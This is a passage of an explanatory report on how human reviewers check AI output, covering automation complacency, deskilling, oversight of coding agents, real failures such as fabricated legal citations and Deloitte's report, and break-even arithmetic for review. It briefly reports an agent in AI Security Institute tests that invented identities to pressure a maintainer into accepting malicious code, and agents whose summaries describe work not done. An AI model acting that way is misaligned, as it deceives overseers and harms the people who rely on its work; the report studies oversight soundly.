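In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in factories and aircraft. She wrote that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching for failures and taking over when one occurs.

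Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention either, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

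Even an attentive operator can't check a computer's decisions by making them again if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than a person. Bainbridge concludes that such an operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, and calls this an impossible task. A recruiter who receives a model's ranking of 2,000 applicants is in much the same position. She can see whether the top ten look reasonable but not whether the applicant ranked 900th should have been among them.

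Her argument applies more directly to a human on the loop than to one who approves each letter. A plant operator may have seconds to react, while a claims handler can stop and open the file. But requiring a click for each letter doesn't solve the problem of missed rare errors. Evans and colleagues note that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like and must dismiss each image themselves.

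Research on other automated systems also suggests that people monitor a system less well when it is more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, but still did worse than people who performed the task manually. However, *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that as automation improves, people's reliance on it increases less than the improvement warrants. The same handler might waste time on hundreds of sound drafts and still miss a serious error in another.

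Expecting accurate work can be enough to reduce checking, even without boredom or fatigue. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed briefs after receiving an estimate of the drafter's error rate. When the estimate was 3% but the true rate was 30%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When given the true rate, it looked something up every time and no wrong figure got through. Across all conditions, it corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. People may respond less sharply to such an estimate, but a firm that tells its reviewers a model is "97% accurate" should be sure that figure holds for the cases they review.

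### Effort and mental fatigue

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of how they used generative AI in their jobs. Workers who had more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, while those who had more confidence in themselves reported more. Workers also said their thinking had shifted toward verifying and adapting the AI's answers.

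Other workers report that supervising AI exhausts them. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers. About 14% of those who used AI at work said they had experienced "AI brain fry", meaning mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. Workers whose AI tools needed close oversight reported about 12% more mental fatigue. But those who used AI to take over routine tasks reported less burnout, so the strain seems to depend on what people do with the tools.

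Self-reports can't show whether reviewers caught fewer errors. A worker who says she thought less about a summary may have been right to, if the summary was easy to verify and the model reliable. Reviewers who no longer notice mistakes can't report them, and may feel that the work is going well. The surveys also can't establish causation. People may trust AI most on simple tasks that need little thought anyway, and jobs that require close oversight of AI may have been tiring before it arrived. To measure how fatigue affects review, an employer could randomly assign people to shorter or longer sessions and compare what share of the same errors each group catches.

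### Loss of skill

Reviewers can lose skills they don't practice, and rebuilding those skills takes longer than recovering from fatigue. Bainbridge argued that people need regular practice to keep their manual skills and to recall their knowledge of a process. An operator who has only watched for a year may have become a beginner again. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would lack the experience her contemporaries had gained by controlling plants themselves. An insurer could face the same problem in ten years if its new claims handlers never decide a claim without first seeing a model's draft.

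Some of the most direct evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

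The study was observational and didn't assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed at the centres over those months could have contributed. The total number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 before AI was introduced to about 1,380 after, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The two groups of patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex didn't capture. Critics have also doubted that experienced doctors could lose a skill within three months.

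A fast decline is easier to explain as a change of habit than as a loss of skill. Doctors used to a marker on the screen may have searched less actively when it was missing, while still knowing how to recognise an adenoma. The difference matters to employers because a reminder might correct a habit, but a lost skill needs practice. A trial could show whether AI caused the drop by randomly giving some doctors access to AI and later testing everyone without it. Repeating the test after a period without AI would help show whether the drop was temporary.

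### Agents that work between approvals

An agent makes review harder because it does more between approvals. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions to settle a claim, and a handler reviews ten claims in an eight-hour day. If she must approve every action, she gets 400 requests and has 72 seconds for each. If she approves only the result, she has 48 minutes per claim, but she has to reconstruct the 40 actions from whatever record the agent leaves. By then, the agent may have worked an early error into a plausible paragraph, as section 2 described.

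Software developers were among the first to work this way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025, most with at least seven years of programming experience. The developers did a good deal of oversight before the agent began, restricting what it could do, drafting plans with it and splitting large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because small jobs finished quickly, and relied mostly on reviewing the code afterwards.

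That review was difficult because the developers hadn't written the code and understood it less well than their own. Asking the agent to fix one problem could also change other parts of the code, so they had to read everything again. Some did. One developer approved every line because colleagues relied on him or her to know exactly how the code worked. Others used shortcuts, which Dhanorkar and colleagues group into four kinds:

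- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on matters they didn't know well.

Each shortcut catches some errors and misses others. Tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for, and some developers had the agent write the tests too. A summary may describe work the agent didn't do. One developer who had only recently learned the programming language Go shipped a feature in it after reading every line, and said the lines "looked legit", but may not have known enough to spot a subtle mistake. Another became more confident when two agents gave similar answers, though both may make the same error (see section 2).

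The interviews show what developers say they do, but not how many errors they missed. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and it's hard to see how a developer could keep the speed gained from an agent while reading everything it writes. But these were experts working on small tasks, and they could often run the code to see whether it worked, while a claims handler has no such test for a letter.

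Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that poor review makes later review worse. An agent produces more material than its user can follow, so the user approves requests without reading them closely. With less practice, the user becomes worse at judging the work, and people new to the job may never learn to judge it. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when training or evaluating the next system. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training could favour those over summaries that prompt scrutiny.

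They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen, and because agents are changing too fast for users to adjust. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because a tired user may not read an explanation, and an explanation can be wrong or make users too trusting.

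This is a position paper, and some parts of its argument are better supported than others. There is good evidence that people miss rare errors and follow wrong advice. The claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them relies mostly on research into older automation and other uses of AI. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and do not test it. A direct test of their main claim would follow the same reviewers for a year and measure the share of errors they catch, while keeping the frequency and difficulty of errors constant. The claim would be much stronger if that share fell more among reviewers who oversaw agents than among similar colleagues who did the work themselves.

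### More code with less human review

At one software company, output more than doubled without an obvious fall in quality. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it merges into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Other changes at the company contributed to this increase, and the paper's main estimate of the gain linked to AI is 1.46 times.

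The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the codebase than a new feature. These results suggest that quality doesn't necessarily collapse when reviewers can't keep up.

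Human review became thinner. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and because volume also grew, the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review replaced some of this human review, and its coverage grew from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

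People still scrutinized AI-written code, however. After the goal was announced, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

A flat revert rate need not mean a flat error rate, because developers can revert only the faults they find. The share of changes they revert is

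$$\text{revert rate} = q \times s \times v$$

where $q$ is the share of changes with a fault, $s$ is the share of those faults that somebody discovers, and $v$ is the share of discovered faults that developers fix by undoing the whole change. If 4% of changes are faulty, developers discover half of the faults and they revert half of those, the revert rate is 1%. If 8% are faulty but developers discover only a quarter, it is still 1%. Discovery could well become slower when fewer people have read the code.

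Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. From the company's data, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times by April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code. Growth in volume also lowers the measured revert rate, because a revert comes later than the change it undoes. If developers revert 2% of changes after three months and volume grows by 10% a month, reverts amount to about 1.5% of the current month's volume.

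The merge rate is even less informative about errors, since it measures the share of changes that passed review. A company whose reviewers approved everything would have a merge rate of 100%.

However, the typical change grew from 35 to 61 lines, so a constant number of faults per change would mean fewer faults per line. The automated reviewers may also have caught much of what people used to catch. He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

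## What has gone wrong in real organisations?

In the best-documented failures, a customer, an academic or a judge usually found the error, rather than the employee or firm that should have checked the output. An airline let a chatbot answer customers without review. A consultancy and many lawyers submitted work they had not verified. Some British employers had managers review a tool's scores, but in practice the scores determined which applicants were rejected.

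### An answer that reached the customer directly

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved relatives. According to the site's chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets in both directions and applied for the refund within a week. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the resulting small claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

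No employee saw the chatbot's answer before Moffatt relied on it, but employees had later chances to correct it. Moffatt called the airline on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be, but there is no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule about claims after travel. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative then admitted that the wording was misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

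Air Canada still refused the refund and denied liability for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

That was the cost of one customer's claim. The decision doesn't record how many other people received the same answer. Few of them would have spent over a year pursuing a few hundred dollars, so a company that learns about its chatbot's errors through legal claims hears only from its most persistent customers.

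The Air Canada case is weaker evidence about LLMs. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI. An older chatbot following a badly written script could have given the same answer.

### A consultancy's report with invented sources

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations gave Deloitte a A$440,000 contract to review the IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The report came out on 4 July 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report*. Deloitte's report cited academic papers that do not exist and, according to CFO Dive, included a made-up quote from a federal court judgment.

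A welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted a journalist, who put questions to the department. In emails the department later released, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw called the allegations serious and asked Deloitte to respond by the end of the day. The Greens, an Australian political party, said in a press release, *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, that the finance department also learned of the errors from the media. Apparently nobody had looked up the references before Deloitte released the report and its client published it. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) acknowledged that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

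Deloitte's corrected version, dated 26 September, disclosed that its staff had used tools based on the LLM GPT-4o, which the original had not mentioned. BusinessNow's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government* says Deloitte admitted that AI had generated some of the errors. A department spokesman declined to say whether he thought AI had done so. LLMs are known to invent references, so AI is the most likely cause, but nobody has published an account of how each error got into the text.

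Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22% of its fee, and the partner responsible was leaving the firm by December 2025. The web page that hosts the report, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), lists another corrected version on 3 February 2026.

Deloitte maintained in its reissued *Statement of Assurance* (2025) that the corrections did not affect the findings, and the department agreed. A critic quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed method that Deloitte had not initially disclosed.

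A statement can be true even if its citation is false. If Deloitte found a fault in the IT system by testing it, that finding doesn't depend on a citation. But where the report relied on published research, replacing an invented paper with a real one shows only that somebody later found a source for the claim. The department would have to check how Deloitte reached each finding, which would repeat much of the work it had paid Deloitte to do.

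### Invented citations in court filings

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, including the cases it cites. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions that deal with such fabrications. It held 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, an article dated 23 November.

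Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, so the total isn't a count of failures by law firms. But some involve large firms, such as Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm that apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors. The firm described some of them as clerical, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), which relays a New York Times report.

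A Louisiana case from the same spring shows more clearly how a check can fail. A lawyer in a personal injury case used the chatbot Claude to write a brief, and a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it over. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found seven quotations that were missing from the rulings cited or misrepresented them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that he fined the lawyer US$1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI. The judge still granted part of the motion.

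The clerk had done their job, but the error survived because the lawyer treated the correction as finished once he had asked for it, and he asked the same system that had invented the quotations. Failed agent runs show a similar pattern, in which an agent responds to a warning but leaves the false information in place (see section 2). Having the clerk check the revised draft too would have taken far less work than the hearing.

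A search will show whether a cited case exists, but someone has to read the judgment to check whether a quotation is accurate or the case supports the argument. According to Blaze News, when the database held around 1,800 cases, about 1,500 involved fabricated case law, 750 misrepresented real cases and 500 contained false quotations, with some in more than one group. A firm that checks only whether its citations exist would miss many of the misrepresentations and false quotations.

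### Scores that decided who was rejected

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined how employers use automated tools in recruitment. Its 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers who volunteered to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO says this was not an audit or an investigation. It concluded that many of the employers were probably making decisions about applicants without meaningful human involvement. Data protection law requires extra safeguards for such decisions.

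Most of the employers thought otherwise. According to the ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, hiring managers had to review the tool's scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates by hand. But the employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates.

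In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates each job candidate red, amber or green and shows the manager their answers. The manager was trained to review everyone, but she reads the green candidates first, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the rejections of red candidates as automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

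This kind of review can look thorough in an employer's records. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the tool rates 150 of them green. The manager reads all 150 applications and turns down 50, so she is on record as disagreeing with the tool about a third of the candidates it favoured. If the tool also rated 40 good applicants red, she probably caught none of those mistakes. Her oversight is effective for the applicants the tool favoured but only nominal for those it marked down.

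The ICO doesn't say how many of the employers had this problem or how many applicants they wrongly rejected. Some thirty volunteers can't represent British employers in general. Employers who volunteer to speak to a regulator may be more careful than others, in which case the practice is more common elsewhere. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals in which 37% said they fully automated rejections. Zinc, which ran the survey, sells background checks to employers, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

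### Recruiters who felt in control

Some American recruiters also felt in charge of hiring while seeing little need to check the AI's work. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals who used generative AI in hiring, between September and December 2025. Most felt that they alone made the decisions and that AI handled minor tasks. Yet one said she could "almost blindly" send on the 15% of candidates an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because the agent followed her instructions. Another used an AI filter for first screening and saw no need to check whom it removed.

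The recruiters also used models to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise interviews. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" because these documents shape a decision before anyone knowingly makes it. One recruiter put AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager. The full transcripts were available, but he said people very rarely looked at them.

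A director of recruitment said his team had scored candidates with an AI-written rubric that nobody had reviewed, and that its seventh item did not belong there. Staff noticed only when they asked whether they should have questioned candidates about that item, and by then it had distorted the rankings. A mistake in a rubric produces correlated errors because it affects every candidate for the job. A manager who carefully compared each candidate with this rubric would have repeated the mistake each time.

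However, AI summaries can influence managers who still control their decisions. A manager who reads an accurate summary saves time and may decide exactly as she would have from the transcript. The interviews can't show how often this happens. To find out, a researcher could give some managers the transcripts and others the AI summaries of the same interviews, then compare whom they choose.

The sample also limits what the study can establish. Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people through LinkedIn, and 19 took part. The other three participants came through acquaintances and referrals. All 22 described their work from memory, and three withheld details because of company policy. But some spoke of pressure that would be hard to see in a laboratory. At one company, using AI to be more productive was to become a corporate goal for the next year, which would give recruiters there a reason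 not to send the AI's work back.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

Charlotin told Robert that invented citations are not a major problem, because 2,334 cases is not many "all things considered". He may be right, but the total can't establish it, because his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, tracks court decisions and not the larger number of filings with fake citations, according to its scope note. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI Hallucinations* (2026) gives reasons the gap could be large. Courts probably overlook many fake citations and do not mention many of those they spot, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

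There have been about 23,000 affected filings if the database contains one in ten of them, or about 233,000 if it contains one in a hundred. Calculating a failure rate would also require an estimate of how many filings people wrote with an LLM.

Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Robert reports that the number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. But the number could also have fallen by 19% between the first and third quarters without any improvement, if judges had stopped writing about errors that no longer surprise them or if recent decisions hadn't yet reached the database. Errors may also have become harder to spot, since a misread judgment attracts less attention than a nonexistent case.

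Counts also depend on what the compiler includes. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October, but that figure includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

Successful reviews are even less visible. Nobody would have heard about the Louisiana clerk who caught the first set of fake quotations if the lawyer had then fixed them properly. Thousands of clerks may catch such errors every week. Published cases leave out these successes, which can make review look worse than it is, but they also leave out undetected errors, which makes it look better. We can't tell from the cases which effect is larger.

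The cases also don't show how often people make similar mistakes without LLMs. The tribunal's decision in *Moffatt* contains two addition errors of C$10 each, both of which reduced the award. People wrote and signed documents containing errors long before LLMs, but news outlets don't report a wrong sum in a small-claims ruling.

Surveys that ask workers how much poor AI-generated work they receive from colleagues can't reliably measure it, because workers can only report the faults they notice and may blame AI for a bad memo that a colleague wrote unaided. If the company running the survey sells training or software to fix the problem, it also has an interest in a high figure.

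### How much working systems depend on people

Studying systems in use, instead of failures, avoids some of this selection. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed people who build AI agents and analysed the 86 systems that were in production or on trial. It reports that 74% rely on human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users check whether the output is correct.

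Only 31 respondents answered that question, so the figure represents 23 systems. The respondents weren't a random sample of all agents in use, because Pan and colleagues recruited through professional networks and events for AI developers. Even with a random sample of 31, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. The paper's summary describes these systems as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods. About half also used another LLM to judge the output, and most of those combined it with human checks.

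Human evaluation can also mean different things, including an expert testing a system before launch and an engineer approving each action afterwards. Of the 60 survey respondents who answered about live systems, 68% said their agent takes no more than about ten steps before a person intervenes. This limits how far an error can spread, but the figure doesn't show whether the person finds it.

Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams. At two of them, an LLM scores its confidence in each response and sends those with low scores to an expert, who also reviews a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal errors in responses the LLM scored highly.

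However, 15 of the 20 teams had no standard set of test tasks with known answers. One of these teams had built an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. The team learned about the agent's mistakes only later, from financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. Until such consequences appear, a team like this relies almost entirely on its reviewers' judgement to assess the agent, so it counts any error they miss as a success.

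## What must a reviewer have to catch and correct a failure?

To catch and correct a wrong output, a reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, the competence to interpret it, time to examine the output, authority to change it, and a reason to use that authority. If she lacks any of these, her signature shows only that she received the output. Even with all five, she can do more harm than good if she introduces more errors than she corrects.

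Suppose an insurer's model mistakes a burst hose for a slow leak and drafts a refusal of the claim. To correct it, the handler has to see the plumber's note, recognise that the policy covers a sudden failure, do both before she must move on to the next draft, think a correction worth the trouble, and change the decision. If she manages each of these five steps for 80% of wrong drafts, independently of the others, she corrects $0.8^5$ of them, or about 33%. If she always failed at any one step, she would correct none, and perfecting a single step would raise her rate only to 41%.

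### Evidence and competence

A handler who sees only the model's summary can check that the letter agrees with the summary. If the summary is wrong, the letter will probably contain the same error, so the two will still match. The reviewer agent in section 2 that approved false financial figures had this problem because it never saw the company filings.

Access to sources can make review faster and more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked requests for default judgments, which are rulings against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. Compared with reviewers who had no assistant, those with an AI assistant that supplied citations were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time. This comparison doesn't show how much the citations contributed. Citations chosen by a model also let the handler check only what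 the model used, so they won't include the plumber's remark if the model didn't use it.

Independence matters even more when an agent argues for its own request. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes an incident from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. A human reviewer caught the attempt. Neely doesn't say how, but anyone reviewing the change could read the code itself instead of relying on what the invented people said about it.

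Reviewers must be able to interpret the evidence, and even experts need to know what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring model that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the reviewer or her supervisor may still have to decide whether the result is unfair. With so few applicants, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the gap is far from statistically significant, so two competent reviewers could disagree about whether there was anything to correct.

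### Time, authority and a reason to object

Lack of time can make the other conditions worthless, as it does for the handler in section 5 who has 58 seconds per letter.

A reviewer's authority can also exist in appearance only. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for choices that seem to affect a system but make no relevant difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The insurer's handler would have only a pseudo-option if she could comment on a refusal but the letter went out anyway. The authority needed depends on the fault. She needs to be able to edit a single letter to correct it, but if a badly worded prompt is producing hundreds of wrongful refusals, somebody has to be able to stop the batch.

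A reviewer with real authority may still have good reasons not to use it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they think they couldn't justify changing it. They also describe a manager who is responsible for fairness in hiring but must invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to add people who look less suitable on paper, she can't satisfy both demands.

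*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a handler values the effort of a careful check at £2, a check catches 80% of errors, and the insurer pays her a bonus for each error she catches. To make checking worth her while, the bonus has to exceed £50 if 5% of drafts are wrong, and £500 if 0.5% are wrong. A bonus as large as £500 would also tempt her to "correct" drafts that were fine.

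### The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues

Sterz and colleagues assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They call an overseer effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it means for the reviewer | Closest requirement above |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Authority, and time to use it |
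| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, including how to reduce the risk | Evidence, competence and time |
| Self-control | She can decide on any available course of action and carry it out | None |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due | A reason to use her authority |

A reviewer also needs self-control, which Sterz and colleagues say includes the ability to keep paying attention. A person may lose that ability when they are exhausted or the job is too dull. A handler could have the file, the knowledge, an hour per claim and full authority, and still stop noticing problems after weeks of sound drafts.

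Their list omits competence because they treat it as a means to the other conditions. A competent person is more likely to know what is happening and to act on it. That works for a definition, but an employer choosing reviewers has to assess competence directly. Similarly, "epistemic access" requires the reviewer to know enough but doesn't specify where that knowledge comes from. When the model's own account may be wrong, the reviewer needs another source.

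The lists also differ on motivation. Fitting intentions are a state of mind, while a reason to object depends partly on how the employer treats people who object, for example whether escalations count against a daily target (see section 1). The two are connected, since *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a motivating and satisfying job could make such intentions more likely.

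Neither list specifies how much of each condition is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave this open on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. But an insurer could then declare its review effective without knowing how many errors it stops. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a later framework with some of the same authors, Gaube, Langer and colleagues instead judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They add that success depends on whether the errors are detectable. A reviewer can't see a bias against one group of customers in a single letter, so they propose that some people correct individual outputs while others monitor results across many cases.

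### When review reduces errors

Gaube and colleagues also warn that human oversight can introduce errors and biases. By the break-even condition from section 1, review removes more errors than it adds only when $ce > f(1-e)$, where $e$ is the model's error rate, $c$ is the catch rate and $f$ is the false override rate. This assumes that each override either corrects a wrong output or makes a right one wrong.

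Suppose a reviewer handles 10,000 cases, with a catch rate of 30% and a false override rate of 1%.

| Model's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 120 | 96 | 376 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 99 | 169 |

The same reviewer slightly improves the weaker model's results and makes the stronger model's much worse. Her review neither helps nor hurts when the model's error rate is $f/(c+f)$, about 3.2% here, where $c$ is the share of wrong outputs she corrects and $f$ is the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides. When 99% of outputs are correct, she has far more opportunities to spoil an output than to repair one, so even a 1% false override rate can introduce more errors than she corrects.

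The inequality means that review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's changes are right. In the first row she makes 216 changes, of which 56% are right, and in the second she makes 129, of which 23% are right. An insurer that doesn't know $e$, $c$ or $f$ can therefore check this by having an expert re-examine a sample of the changed letters, which is much less work than auditing all 10,000. The sample won't show how many errors she missed. To measure that, the insurer needs cases with known answers, such as seeded errors (see section 10).

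The example keeps $c$ and $f$ fixed, but a reviewer may become more reluctant to object as errors become rarer. Section 5 described a reviewer who adjusted perfectly and, at a 1% error rate, caught 10% of errors while spoiling 0.05% of correct outputs. At those rates, 100 errors would fall to about 95. This is better than the 169 in the example, but the reviewer would have to read 10,000 letters to reduce the total by about five.

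The calculation also counts overrides one at a time. If the handler notices that five wrongful refusals share a phrase and traces the phrase to the prompt, correcting the prompt may prevent hundreds more. A handler who does this occasionally can be worth having even if her record on individual letters fails the test.

### When some errors matter more

To take account of how much harm each error does, let $L$ be the harm avoided by correcting an error, $K$ the harm done by spoiling a correct output and $v$ the cost of reviewing one case. Review is then worthwhile when

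$$ceL > f(1-e)K + v$$

At the 1% error rate, the reviewer corrects 30 errors and introduces 99 by spoiling correct outputs. If her time cost nothing, review would be worthwhile only if the average benefit of correcting an error was more than 3.3 times the average harm of spoiling an output. If each review costs £2 and each spoiled output costs £50, correcting an error must save about £830 on average for review to break even.

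Now suppose that five of the 100 errors leave families in uninhabitable houses, at a cost of £50,000 each, and that every other error costs £50. If the handler catches 30% of both kinds, she prevents an average of 1.5 severe errors, and the net benefit is about £51,000 even though total errors rise to 169. If she catches only 10% of the severe ones, the benefit falls to about £1,500. The insurer should therefore estimate the catch rate for severe errors separately instead of basing this decision on an overall rate. It should also check whether the handler's own mistakes can be severe, because the benefit would disappear if two of the 99 letters she spoiled wrongly refused similar families.

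*Counting the Bandages* models checking in terms of time. It assumes that checking never spoils a correct draft, so the only reason to stop is that finding errors takes too long. Suppose checking a draft for errors takes five minutes on average, repairing an error takes ten, and dealing with a missed error takes 600. Checking then saves time only if more than $5/(600-10)$ of drafts, or about 0.85%, are wrong. Allowing for spoiled drafts would raise this threshold.

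An insurer can't stop checking just because a vendor claims an error rate below 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low for its own letters, the insurer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. That figure assumes that errors are independent. With the correlation of 0.01 used in section 2, 352 drafts from a single month would provide only as much evidence as about 78 independent ones.

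### Can review make a bad system look safe?

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that oversight requirements can cause harm by making people comfortable with systems they would otherwise reject. He examined 41 policy documents and found that they relied on people for oversight that most research suggests people can't do reliably. The promise of a human check gives governments a reason to adopt a faulty algorithm without fixing it.

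One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consult its scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, arguing that there is no reason to use the scores if they may not change any sentences, since they could not then improve sentencing.

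Green makes a similar argument about frequent overrides. Some official guidance treats a high rate of agreement as a sign that the human reviewer isn't really deciding. He replies that if a system needs constant correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it. The break-even test supports his doubt about counting overrides. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer changes 10% of its outputs, at least nine out of ten of her changes are to outputs that were already correct.

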